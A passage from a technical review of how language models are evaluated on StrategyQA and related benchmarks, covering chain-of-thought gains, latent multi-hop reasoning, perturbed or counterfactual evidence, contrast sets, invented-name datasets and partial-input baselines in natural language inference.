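The models' reluctance to decline depends partly on the prompt, which also told them to answer such questions with only yes or no. When Wen and colleagues removed that instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 declined much more often. Unrelated text had the opposite effect on PubmedQA, another biomedical dataset, where Flan-T5 went from never declining to declining more than 90% of the time.

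Text on the topic but insufficient to answer the question may encourage a model to guess. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no context but only 18.6% when it had search results. Declining isn't always the right response, though. Wen and colleagues sampled BioASQ answers that GPT-3.5 gave without context, and about nine in ten were correct.

### Whether stronger models still show a flat curve

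No one appears to have repeated Liang and colleagues' StrategyQA experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so whether the flat curve persists is unknown. On other questions, recent models respond strongly to evidence. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search raised claim-checking accuracy by 27 to 42 points. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well with search results as with only the right pages when the search had found all of those pages. They lost much more accuracy when it had missed some. Gemini models lost accuracy even when the search had found all the right pages, often citing the right page but reading the wrong value from it.

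A model usually cannot answer questions about a particular document from memory, but StrategyQA's facts come from Wikipedia. A current model may already know most of them, so its curve on StrategyQA could be flat for the opposite reason to UnifiedQA's.

A curve can also be flat because the remaining paragraphs are still enough to answer the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. When the passages were partly degraded but still contained the answer, the models' accuracy on the questions they answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) avoids this problem in its language puzzles by deleting one example that the solution requires, so each solvable puzzle has an unsolvable version.

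*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests why a model fails even when the evidence is available. It first retests each failed question with only the correct sources. If the model fails again, the paper counts the error as an interpretation error. If the model succeeds, a second test adds the original search results back, and a failure then counts as distraction. On StrategyQA, the same two tests would show how many errors in the 100% setting come from the distractors and how many from difficulty with the evidence itself.

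## Large language models answering StrategyQA with no facts and no written steps

RoBERTa*, trained on other questions from StrategyQA, scored 63.6% when given only the questions, without supporting facts. By 2022, much larger models could match that score with only a few example questions in their prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of prompt. In direct answering, each example pairs a question with its answer, and the model answers without writing any steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example also contains intermediate steps, so the model writes steps before it answers. One example question is whether a pear would sink in water. Its steps are that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water's, so a pear would float. Neither prompt supplies facts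 about the question the model has to answer, so accuracy with either prompt is no-evidence accuracy.

The accuracy of Google's PaLM in direct answering rose with size, from 55.6% with 8 billion parameters to 58.4% with 62 billion and 68.6% with 540 billion. Writing out steps lowered the smallest version's score by 2 points but raised the largest's to 77.8%, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives 75.6% for the largest. Both figures are higher than 69.4%, the best earlier score by a single model on StrategyQA's leaderboard.

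Writing out steps did not help every large model. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 65.9% without them and 65.4% with them. The smallest GPT-3 scored 0.9% with steps, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, so such low scores probably reflect missing answers more than wrong ones.

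### Direct answering catches up

Two years later, the largest models did almost as well without written steps. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without a chain of thought. The results below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained instructions but no worked examples. When the models answered directly, the answer appeared within the first 60 characters on average, which leaves little room for written steps.

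| Model | StrategyQA, chain of thought (%) | StrategyQA, direct answer (%) | Gain from steps (points) | Gain on GSM8K (points) | Gain on MATH (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 85.5 | −1.0 | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 84.5 | −2.3 | 62.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.3 | 83.8 | 1.5 | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 | 76.3 | 3.8 | 33.9 | 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 55.8 | 10.3 | 49.0 | 6.3 |
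| Mean of all 14 models | 73.0 | 68.7 | 4.3 | 52.2 | 27.6 |

GPT-4o scored 85.5% without search, supporting facts or written steps, close to the 87% that StrategyQA's authors scored on 100 questions when they could search Wikipedia.

The average gain of 4.3 points comes mostly from the weaker models. The seven that scored below 70% when answering directly gained 7.7 points on average, and the other seven gained 1.0. Sprague and colleagues found significant gains on StrategyQA for ten models, using a strict threshold because they made many comparisons.

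Some of the weaker models' gains from written steps have little to do with reasoning. When answering directly, Gemma 2 9B gave no readable answer to 11.7% of the questions. If the scoring counted those as wrong, and the model would have guessed half of them correctly, its direct score would rise from 66.4% to about 72%, and its gain would shrink from 7.3 points to between 1 and 2. Mistral 7B's direct score rose from 55.8% to 72.0% when the prompt included six examples, slightly above its score with both examples and written steps. But Qwen 2 7B gained more from written steps with examples (13.0 points) than without them (8.4), so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain every gain.

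Written steps help more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set, than on StrategyQA. To correct for guessing on yes/no questions, one can again divide each average gain by the average error rate in direct answering. By this measure, writing steps removes about 14% of the errors on StrategyQA, 35% on MATH and 77% on GSM8K. The yes/no format therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between StrategyQA and GSM8K. Writing steps also lowered the 14 models' average score on MuSiQue by about a point, even though its answers are open-ended.

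Sprague and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work it takes to carry out the steps. In a further experiment on mathematics and logic, they had models write a formal plan for each problem, such as a short program. Models did much worse when they answered straight from the plan than when they worked through it in writing, and running the plan on a computer usually worked best. Written steps seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which StrategyQA requires little of. For example, once a model has the depth of the Black Sea and the depth that sunlight reaches, it only has to compare the two numbers.

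This explanation fits the small gains, but it doesn't establish whether a model that answers directly is reasoning internally, relying on associations or remembering the item. Sprague and colleagues did not check the models for contamination.

### StrategyQA scores in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a plain StrategyQA accuracy for the strongest current models. One reason may be that little room for improvement remains, since experts agreed with only 94% of the recorded answers they checked.

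*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports StrategyQA results for fairly recent models on a measure called CQ. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.704, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 both score 0.624. CQ scores can't be compared with the accuracies above. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 85.3% in Sprague and colleagues' test but has a CQ of only 0.368, lower than the much smaller Phi-2's.

Researchers also use different sets of questions. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, ran three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on what they call StrategyQA's full test set of 687 questions. The original test set has 490, and its public file has no answers. The 687 questions probably come from the 2,290 public training questions, since 687 is exactly 30% of 2,290. If so, their answers, facts and steps have been online for years.

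### Combining facts without writing them down

A model that writes no steps may still have combined the facts internally. Yang and colleagues measured how often models do this when shortcuts are unlikely to help. They built SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 two-step prompts. In a typical prompt, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a particular person was born. It has to recall the year and then the winner, without writing the year.

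The researchers guarded against other ways of getting the answer:

1. They kept a prompt only if its starting point (here, the person) and its answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. This makes it unlikely that a model learned a direct association between them.
2. They asked for each fact separately and counted only the prompts for which the model knew both.
3. They removed the identifying details, for example by replacing the name with "the person", and asked again. If the model had answered the full prompt correctly and still gave the same answer, they excluded the prompt as guessable.
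4. They excluded responses in which the model wrote out the intermediate fact or listed several possible answers.

GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining prompts correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4%. GPT-4o's score rose to 92.8% when it could write its steps, so it had learned the facts but could seldom combine them without written steps.

These averages depend heavily on the mix of prompts. The intermediate fact is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 prompts, and GPT-4o got only 5.7% of those right. It got 84.5% right when the intermediate fact was a country, as in a prompt about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. That figure is much less precise because it comes from only 166 prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data.

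On a similar dataset without these precautions, the average success rate was about three times as high. Yang and colleagues also examined an older set of two-step questions about celebrities. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in a public training corpus.

Outsiders can't check the training text of most models, but they can check OLMo 7B's. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the starting point and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. They took 110 prompts for which the model learned both facts, and tested them on versions of the model saved during training. The model answered 13 of these combined prompts correctly at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the separate facts first. This is good evidence that latent reasoning occurs, though rarely in this model.

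*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested newer models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with their written reasoning switched off. On questions whose facts they knew, the models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, but they correctly answered at most 12% of those requiring four or more steps. The questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so better models may not explain all of the improvement over 8%.

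The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. They scored at least 94% on questions of up to three steps, even though invented names replaced the real ones and the prompt included 16 irrelevant chains of facts. They could therefore combine facts without writing out steps, but had more trouble when they also had to retrieve the facts from memory. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests one reason may be that a model's later layers often fail to use the intermediate fact, even when its earlier layers retrieve it correctly.

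Smaller models may lack even the ability to combine facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each model was given the birth years of three people and, for each of them, the name of another person of the same age. It then had to say when one of those other people was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers used three people because with two, guessing would have scored 50%, as it does on StrategyQA.

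Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, scored 68.6% on StrategyQA when answering directly. It was trained differently, so it may be better at combining facts. Still, scoring above chance on StrategyQA is weak evidence that a small model can combine facts.

### Correct answers with wrong steps

Written steps do not guarantee sound reasoning either. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that LaMDA, another Google model, had written for GSM8K problems it answered correctly. Only one or two (the paper gives both numbers) reached the answer through faulty reasoning because, they explain, it is hard to arrive at the right number by chance. They warn that a wrong chain is much more likely to end in the right answer on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, but they did not count how often this happened on StrategyQA.

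The guessing formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model either reasons correctly or guesses, and half its guesses are right. There are then as many lucky guesses as wrong answers. If A is the model's accuracy,

share of correct answers that are lucky = (1 − A)/A.

If unsound answers are right half the time, lucky guesses make up about 29% (0.222/0.778) of PaLM 540B's correct answers with a chain of thought, and about 18% of GPT-4o's. The estimate is too high if some errors come from false beliefs or wrong recorded answers, because those errors have no matching lucky guesses. It is too low if associations make unsound answers right more than half the time.

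Yoran and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They inspected Llama-2-13B's answers and found faulty steps behind about three in ten of the correct ones, though their sample was not random.

A wrong reasoning step often leaves a yes/no answer unchanged but usually makes a GSM8K answer wrong. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong GSM8K answers and found that 46% came from almost correct reasoning chains. Scoring only the final answer can therefore overestimate reasoning on StrategyQA and underestimate it on GSM8K.

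The written steps may also have no influence on the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on other tasks by having LaMDA give its answer before its steps. Writing the steps first clearly helped on one of these tasks, which also used yes/no questions and asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible. LaMDA scored 59.5% with no steps, 63.0% with steps after the answer and 85.8% with steps before it.

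GPT-4o answered 85.5% of StrategyQA questions correctly without written steps and 84.5% with them. These overall scores don't show how many answers the steps changed. The steps might have changed almost none, or they might have corrected all of the 14.5% it got wrong and turned correct answers into wrong ones on another 15.5%. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would show how many changed.

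Checking the chains automatically is difficult. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, four measures based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words identified no wrong StrategyQA answers for any of the three models. The length of the chain worked better, with an F1 between 0.46 and 0.58. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that were flagged. These methods learn to predict whether the final answer is correct, so even a perfect one would pass a chain that reached the right answer through a wrong step.

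### How much of a high direct score could be reasoning

GPT-4o's direct score is too high to come mainly from random guessing, and it shows that a model can answer most StrategyQA questions without the supporting facts or written steps. It is harder to determine how much of the score comes from latent reasoning.

If a model has learned all the facts, combines them internally on a share c of the questions and guesses on the rest, the guessing formula gives an accuracy of (1 + c)/2.

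Success rates measured on other two-step questions give very different predictions for StrategyQA:

| Source of c | c (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, intermediate fact is a year (Yang and colleagues) | 5.7 | 53 |
| Three newer models, facts from memory (*ImplicitHop*) | 37 to 64 | 69 to 82 |
| GPT-4o, intermediate fact is a country (Yang and colleagues) | 84.5 | 92 |

To reach 85.5% in this way, GPT-4o would need a c of 71%. Latent reasoning could account for the whole score if GPT-4o combined StrategyQA's facts as well as it combines facts about countries. If it combined them as poorly as it combines facts about years, nearly all of its margin above chance would have to come from something else, such as association or memory of the questions.

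StrategyQA questions may also be easier to answer without written steps than the prompts in SOCRATES. A model must recall the birth year before it can find that year's Nobel Prize winner. The Aristotle question names both Aristotle and the laptop, so a model can recall his dates and the date of the first laptop separately, then compare them. The poor results with years in SOCRATES therefore don't show that a model would fail to compare dates.

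Yang and colleagues left out comparison questions because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers. Their test for guessing, if applied to StrategyQA, would change "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" to "Did the person use a laptop?" and exclude the original question if the model still answered no. If a model reasoned correctly about the original questions but guessed at random on the altered ones, it would repeat its answer half the time, and the test would discard about half of the questions it had reasoned about correctly.

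## Changing the facts so that the correct answer flips

Yang and colleagues checked for guessing by changing the question. A tester can also keep the question and change the supporting facts so that they lead to the opposite answer. A model that answers from those facts should then change its answer, while one that answers from memory should not.

Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Deduction under Perturbed Evidence*, did this to 325 StrategyQA items. They usually changed only one or two words or numbers, and they avoided the word "not" because they did not want to test how well models handle negation. One of their items reads in full:

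| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a pear sink in water? | Would a pear sink in water? |
| Fact 1 | The density of a pear is 0.59 g/cm³. | The density of a pear is 2 g/cm³. |
| Fact 2 | The density of water is 1 g/cm³. | The density of water is 1 g/cm³. |
| Fact 3 | Objects sink if they are denser than the surrounding fluid. | Objects sink if they are denser than the surrounding fluid. |
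| Answer | No | Yes |

The edit changes the wording in 173 items. For example, methane becomes yellow instead of colourless, and therefore visible to the naked eye. In the other 152 items, the edit changes numbers, such as the pear's density.

### What the two scores can show

A model that reasons correctly from only the supplied facts scores 100% on both the original and altered versions. A model that ignores the facts gives the same answer to both versions of an item and is right about exactly one of them, so its two scores add up to 100%. If it has a perfect memory, for example, it scores 100% on the original version and 0% on the altered one. A total clearly above 100% means that the facts changed some of the model's answers.

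If a model answers that the pear sinks, it probably used the altered density or guessed correctly, since what it remembers would lead it to answer "no." If it answers "no," it may have reasoned from the density it remembers, associated fruit with floating, or remembered the published item. Wei and colleagues used the same question as a worked example in their prompts, so later models may well have seen it. The test can therefore show whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, but it can't show whether a model that relied on memory reasoned from remembered facts.

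Sonkar and Baraniuk tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 91.9% on the original facts to 46.7% on the altered ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 84.6% to 38.6%. A model that ignored the facts would have two accuracies that add up to 100%. GPT-4's add up to 138.6% and GPT-3.5's to 123.2%, so both models used the facts some of the time.

A simple mixture gives a rough idea of how often. It is only an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose a model follows the supplied facts with probability p, always correctly, and otherwise answers from memory with accuracy a. An answer from memory is right for the altered item exactly when it is wrong for the original, so

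original score = p + (1 − p) × a

altered score = p + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

sum of the two scores = 1 + p.

GPT-4's scores add up to 1.386, which gives p ≈ 0.39, and the first line then gives a ≈ 0.87. In this picture, GPT-4 answered about four items in ten from the facts and the rest from a memory that was right 87% of the time. The same calculation works for each type of edit:

| Model | Edits | Original facts (%) | Altered facts (%) | Drop (points) | p | a |
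|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All | 84.6 | 38.6 | 46.0 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| | Wording | 94.1 | 35.4 | 58.7 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| | Numbers | 74.4 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | All | 91.9 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| | Wording | 94.1 | 43.8 | 50.3 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| | Numbers | 89.4 | 50.0 | 39.4 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Sonkar and Baraniuk conclude from the smaller drops in accuracy that both models handle changed numbers better than changed wording. But in the mixture the drop is (1 − p) × (2a − 1), so it also shrinks when the model's memory is less accurate. GPT-4's p is almost the same for both types of edit. GPT-3.5's p is lower for changed numbers by roughly two standard errors, which suggests, if anything, that it handles them worse than changed wording.

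The assumption that a model always follows the facts correctly is generous. If GPT-4 drew the right conclusion only 90% of the time when it used the facts, p would be about 0.48. Some of the altered items are also faulty. One renames Marx's *Communist Manifesto* the "capitalist manifesto" and treats as correct the conclusion that Marx did not influence China's Communist Party, which doesn't follow. The paper gives no human score for the altered items, so it is unclear how many points models lost because of such faults.

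Whatever the mixture, the sum of the two scores minus 100% equals the share of items a model got right in both versions minus the share it got wrong in both. GPT-4 must therefore have answered at least 38.6% of the items correctly in both versions, and at most 46.7%.

### Rejecting a false premise

Pears float, so a model that is told a pear is twice as dense as water and still answers "no" when asked whether a pear would sink has given the true answer. It may have detected the error. Sonkar and Baraniuk's first prompt told the model to reason on the evidence provided, but not what to do if that evidence was false. A low score may therefore reflect how the model interpreted the instruction rather than an inability to reason from the altered facts.

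The second prompt supports this objection. It presented the altered facts as a student's responses, implying that they might be wrong, and asked the model to predict the student's answer. GPT-4's score rose by 16 points to 62.7%. The facts and questions were the same, so GPT-4 could already draw at least some of the conclusions it failed to give under the first prompt. If its memory was still right 87% of the time, p rose from 0.39 to about 0.57.

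GPT-4 still missed more than a third of the items. Some of these misses are defensible, because a student who gives the wrong density for a pear may still have seen one float. Sonkar and Baraniuk did not run the second prompt with the original facts, so there is no baseline for how well GPT-4 predicts the answers of students whose facts are right.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the same version of GPT-4 on StrategyQA's 2,290 public training questions. Without evidence, GPT-4 got 77.3% right, below the 87% that the mixture implies it would get from memory. The gap may arise because the 325 edited items are easier than those questions. If they aren't, no single value of p fits both of GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 would have to follow the facts on about 64% of the original items but only 31% of the altered ones. This would be expected if it often detected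 the false facts and answered from memory instead.

Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 readily accepts some false evidence. They had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting the opposite of the answer GPT-4 had given from memory. They kept the 1,356 questions for which the passages supported their answers and GPT-4's own answers were stable. With two of these passages in the prompt, GPT-4 chose "Uncertain" 10% of the time and kept its original answer in only 13.0% of the remaining cases. When one passage supported each side, it kept its answer 72.8% of the time.

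The style of the evidence may explain part of the contrast with Sonkar and Baraniuk's results. On PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, Xie and colleagues found that models often ignored passages in which one name replaced another. One such passage called London the capital of the United States but still placed the Washington Monument there. They blame the incoherence of such text. The altered pear facts are false but coherent, so this can't be the whole explanation. A passage written to support an answer probably often states it outright, whereas the model has to infer the answer from the pear facts.

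### Newer models

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) is one of several recent papers on context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. These papers don't use the flipped StrategyQA items, but they show how much a model's answers depend on the instruction.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions, without saying which source to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second experiment with 100 questions, all five models tested gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they did so much less often:

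| Model | False answers when told to use own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 |

So changing the instruction can move some models' scores from one extreme almost to the other. However, the false sentence stated the answer, so the models only had to repeat it. They also often had no correct memory to override. Without the sentence, Claude answered 52% of the 450 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62%. But even on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects, both followed the false sentence 98.7% of the time.

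A subject's fame mattered more when the model had answered the question before it saw the false sentence. Claude then switched its answer on 95% of the questions about the least-known subjects and 72% of those about the best-known. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact is disputed or changes over time is a stronger predictor, and that models were harder to persuade about such facts. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect, perhaps because PopQA's facts are mostly stable. The densities and depths in StrategyQA are mostly stable too.

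A model told to use only a passage, or only its own knowledge, can still be influenced by the other. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, chose questions with more than one published answer and identified the answer each model consistently preferred. They then gave the model a passage that supported this answer, a plausible one that contradicted it, or an absurd one that contradicted it. An absurd passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with the supporting passage, 33.7% with the plausible contradiction and 71.8% with the absurd one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with a supporting passage.

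False premises seem to cause more trouble when a model must combine facts, as StrategyQA requires. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, asked models yes/no questions about causes. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The model has to treat the false premise as true and combine it with what it learned about deserts in training. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with what they had learned, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted it. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples helped only slightly.

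The pear item is easier in this respect, because the prompt contains all three facts it needs. The methane item is more like the cactus question, because the model must supply the rule that coloured gases are visible. Scoring the two kinds of item separately would show whether a model has trouble accepting a false fact or combining it with a remembered one.

### Editing the question and keeping the facts true

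A tester can avoid false premises by editing the question so that its true answer changes. In an invented example, the tester could start with "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" and replace the Black Sea with the Sea of Azov, which is only about 14 metres deep. Under StrategyQA's recorded rule that sunlight reaches down to 1,000 metres, the answer changes from no to yes. A model that merely associates the bottom of a sea with darkness will answer no both times.

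Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call a group of such near-identical items a contrast set. Specialists, in most cases the datasets' makers, wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, usually spending one to three minutes per edit. In reading-comprehension tests, where the passage is meant to be the authority, some edits changed the passage instead of the question, for instance by swapping the dates of two events.

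Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) illustrates this with a pair of questions from HotpotQA. The first asks which plant genus has more species, Marsilea or Brabejum, and the second asks which has fewer. A model that has only learned to connect "Marsilea" with "more" can get the first question right, but it will probably get the second wrong. On pairs of yes/no questions with opposite answers, a model that always gives the same answer has a consistency of zero, and random guessing gives 25%.

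On BoolQ, which like StrategyQA has yes/no answers, RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on 339 edited items. It answered every question correctly in 59.0% of the 70 sets. On DROP, the numerical reading test, another model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39.0%. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered at least 100 original and 100 edited items from each of four other datasets. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items.

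Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't establish that a model has the intended ability, because nobody can write every relevant edit. A model may also know the answer to each version separately. If it remembers that the Sea of Azov is shallow and the Black Sea is deep, it can pass without comparing either depth with how far sunlight reaches. This is less likely with mathematics problems whose numbers have been changed, because there are far more possible versions than a model could have seen.

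### Invented people and places

When a question is about invented people and places, a model has no facts about them to remember and no false premise to reject. Such questions become more necessary as models learn more. MuSiQue's questions were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text, but *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) cites an F1 of over 26% on MuSiQue for Llama 3.3 70B without any documents.

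Gu and colleagues start from connected facts in Wikidata, a public database, and produce two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Related names change together, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each version has 6,290 documents, about 161,000 facts and about 1,200 multi-hop questions, which require the same steps in both versions.

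They then compute the

knowledge advantage gap = score with real names − score with invented names.

Without documents, a model should score close to zero on open-ended questions about invented names, so the gap between its scores on familiar and invented names measures what memory contributes. With documents, any remaining gap means familiar names still help even though the text contains the facts. Gu and colleagues found that searching the documents raised scores on both versions and sometimes narrowed the gap, but did not close it. If they had used only invented names, they could not have told whether a model failed because the steps were too hard or because it lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on.

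*PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a new fictional universe on demand, which also ensures that a model hasn't seen the questions before. The tester can set the number of reasoning steps and documents, and the F1 of the models tested fell steeply as both increased. Invented names are not necessarily an obstacle by themselves, though, since the models in *ImplicitHop* handled them well when the prompt contained the facts.

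The opposite approach is to keep the model from memorizing the facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which labels such as PERSON184 replaced most names, and used the same labels when testing them. These models did little better than chance when they had to recall facts, but they used supplied evidence better than otherwise identical models trained on ordinary text. At 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the models trained with labels had an F1 of 93.9 on FEVER, a claim-checking test, compared with 84.1 for the ordinary models, and an accuracy of 28.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 23.8%. These are small models, fine-tuned for each task, so the advantage may not carry over to larger ones. The labels also show whether a name belongs to a person or a place, which may help by itself.

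This method would suit only some StrategyQA questions. Replacing names would stop a model from using memorized facts about Aristotle or the Black Sea. It would leave "Would a pear sink in water?" unchanged, because Gu and colleagues deliberately keep general knowledge that is not tied to a name.

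## Deleting part of the input in inference and reading-comprehension tests

Another check is to delete part of each test item and measure how much accuracy remains. This takes less work than editing facts or inventing names, which both require writing new items. A model tested this way, and often trained this way too, is called a partial-input baseline. The question-only model that scored 63.6% on StrategyQA is one example, but most of the debate over what such scores show is about another task, natural language inference.

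In that task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The label describes a relation between the sentences, so the hypothesis alone should give no clue to it. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions as premises and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. Their instructions included this example:

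| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, but it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. With three labels, g in the guessing formula is about one third, so the classifier could determine the labels of about half of the items without the premise. On MultiNLI, a successor with premises from several genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the majority baseline is about 35%.

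In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They tried ten inference datasets and clearly beat the majority baseline on six. On the other four, the network gave the most common label every time.

### Words that give the label away

To find the clues, Poliak and colleagues calculated what share of each word's occurrences fell under each label. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "asleep" and "sleeps" were also among the top ten words for that label. Most captions describe an activity, and a worker in a hurry can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" was also on the list, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

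Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones add a detail or a purpose, often with "because". The dog example in the instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers picked up these habits from it. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, while short ones are more often entailed.

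Each of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of them, so the classifier must be combining many small clues. This makes artefacts hard to remove. Deleting every contradiction containing "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

Some clues come from knowledge about the world rather than from artefacts. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The network scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. On another dataset, the network seems to have relied on bad grammar. The hypotheses were created by automatically swapping words, and the swaps that changed the meaning often made the sentence ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not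 entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as entailed.

A hypothesis-only model that uses world knowledge skips the intended task of reading the premise, but on StrategyQA recalling facts can be part of the intended reasoning.

Newer data has the same problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that language models share writing habits that differ from people's.

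### Reading comprehension without the passage or the question

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the method to five datasets in which a model answers a question about a passage. They kept each model's design the same but corrupted its data, either by pairing each passage with a random question or by scrambling the passage.

bAbI is a set of 20 tasks whose short texts are generated from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. On task 18, a model given only the question scored 91%, while the same kind of model given the passage as well scored 93%. On task 3, a model given only the passage scored 60%, while one given both scored 39%. Extra input should not make a task harder, so the model with both must have learned badly. A small gap between partial and full input can therefore result from a weak full-input model as well as from the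 dataset.

Deleting part of the input lowered scores much more on SQuAD, whose answers are spans of text from Wikipedia passages. F1 was 79.1 with the question and passage, 14.8 with only the passage, and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset unusually carefully designed, and they recommend reporting question-only and passage-only scores for every new dataset. They also recommend checking how much of the passage a model needs. For a multi-hop question, this could mean giving the model only one paragraph.

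### How an artefact can escape the test

A low partial-input score is weaker evidence than it looks. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that passes the test and is nevertheless trivial. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and one in each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
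|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
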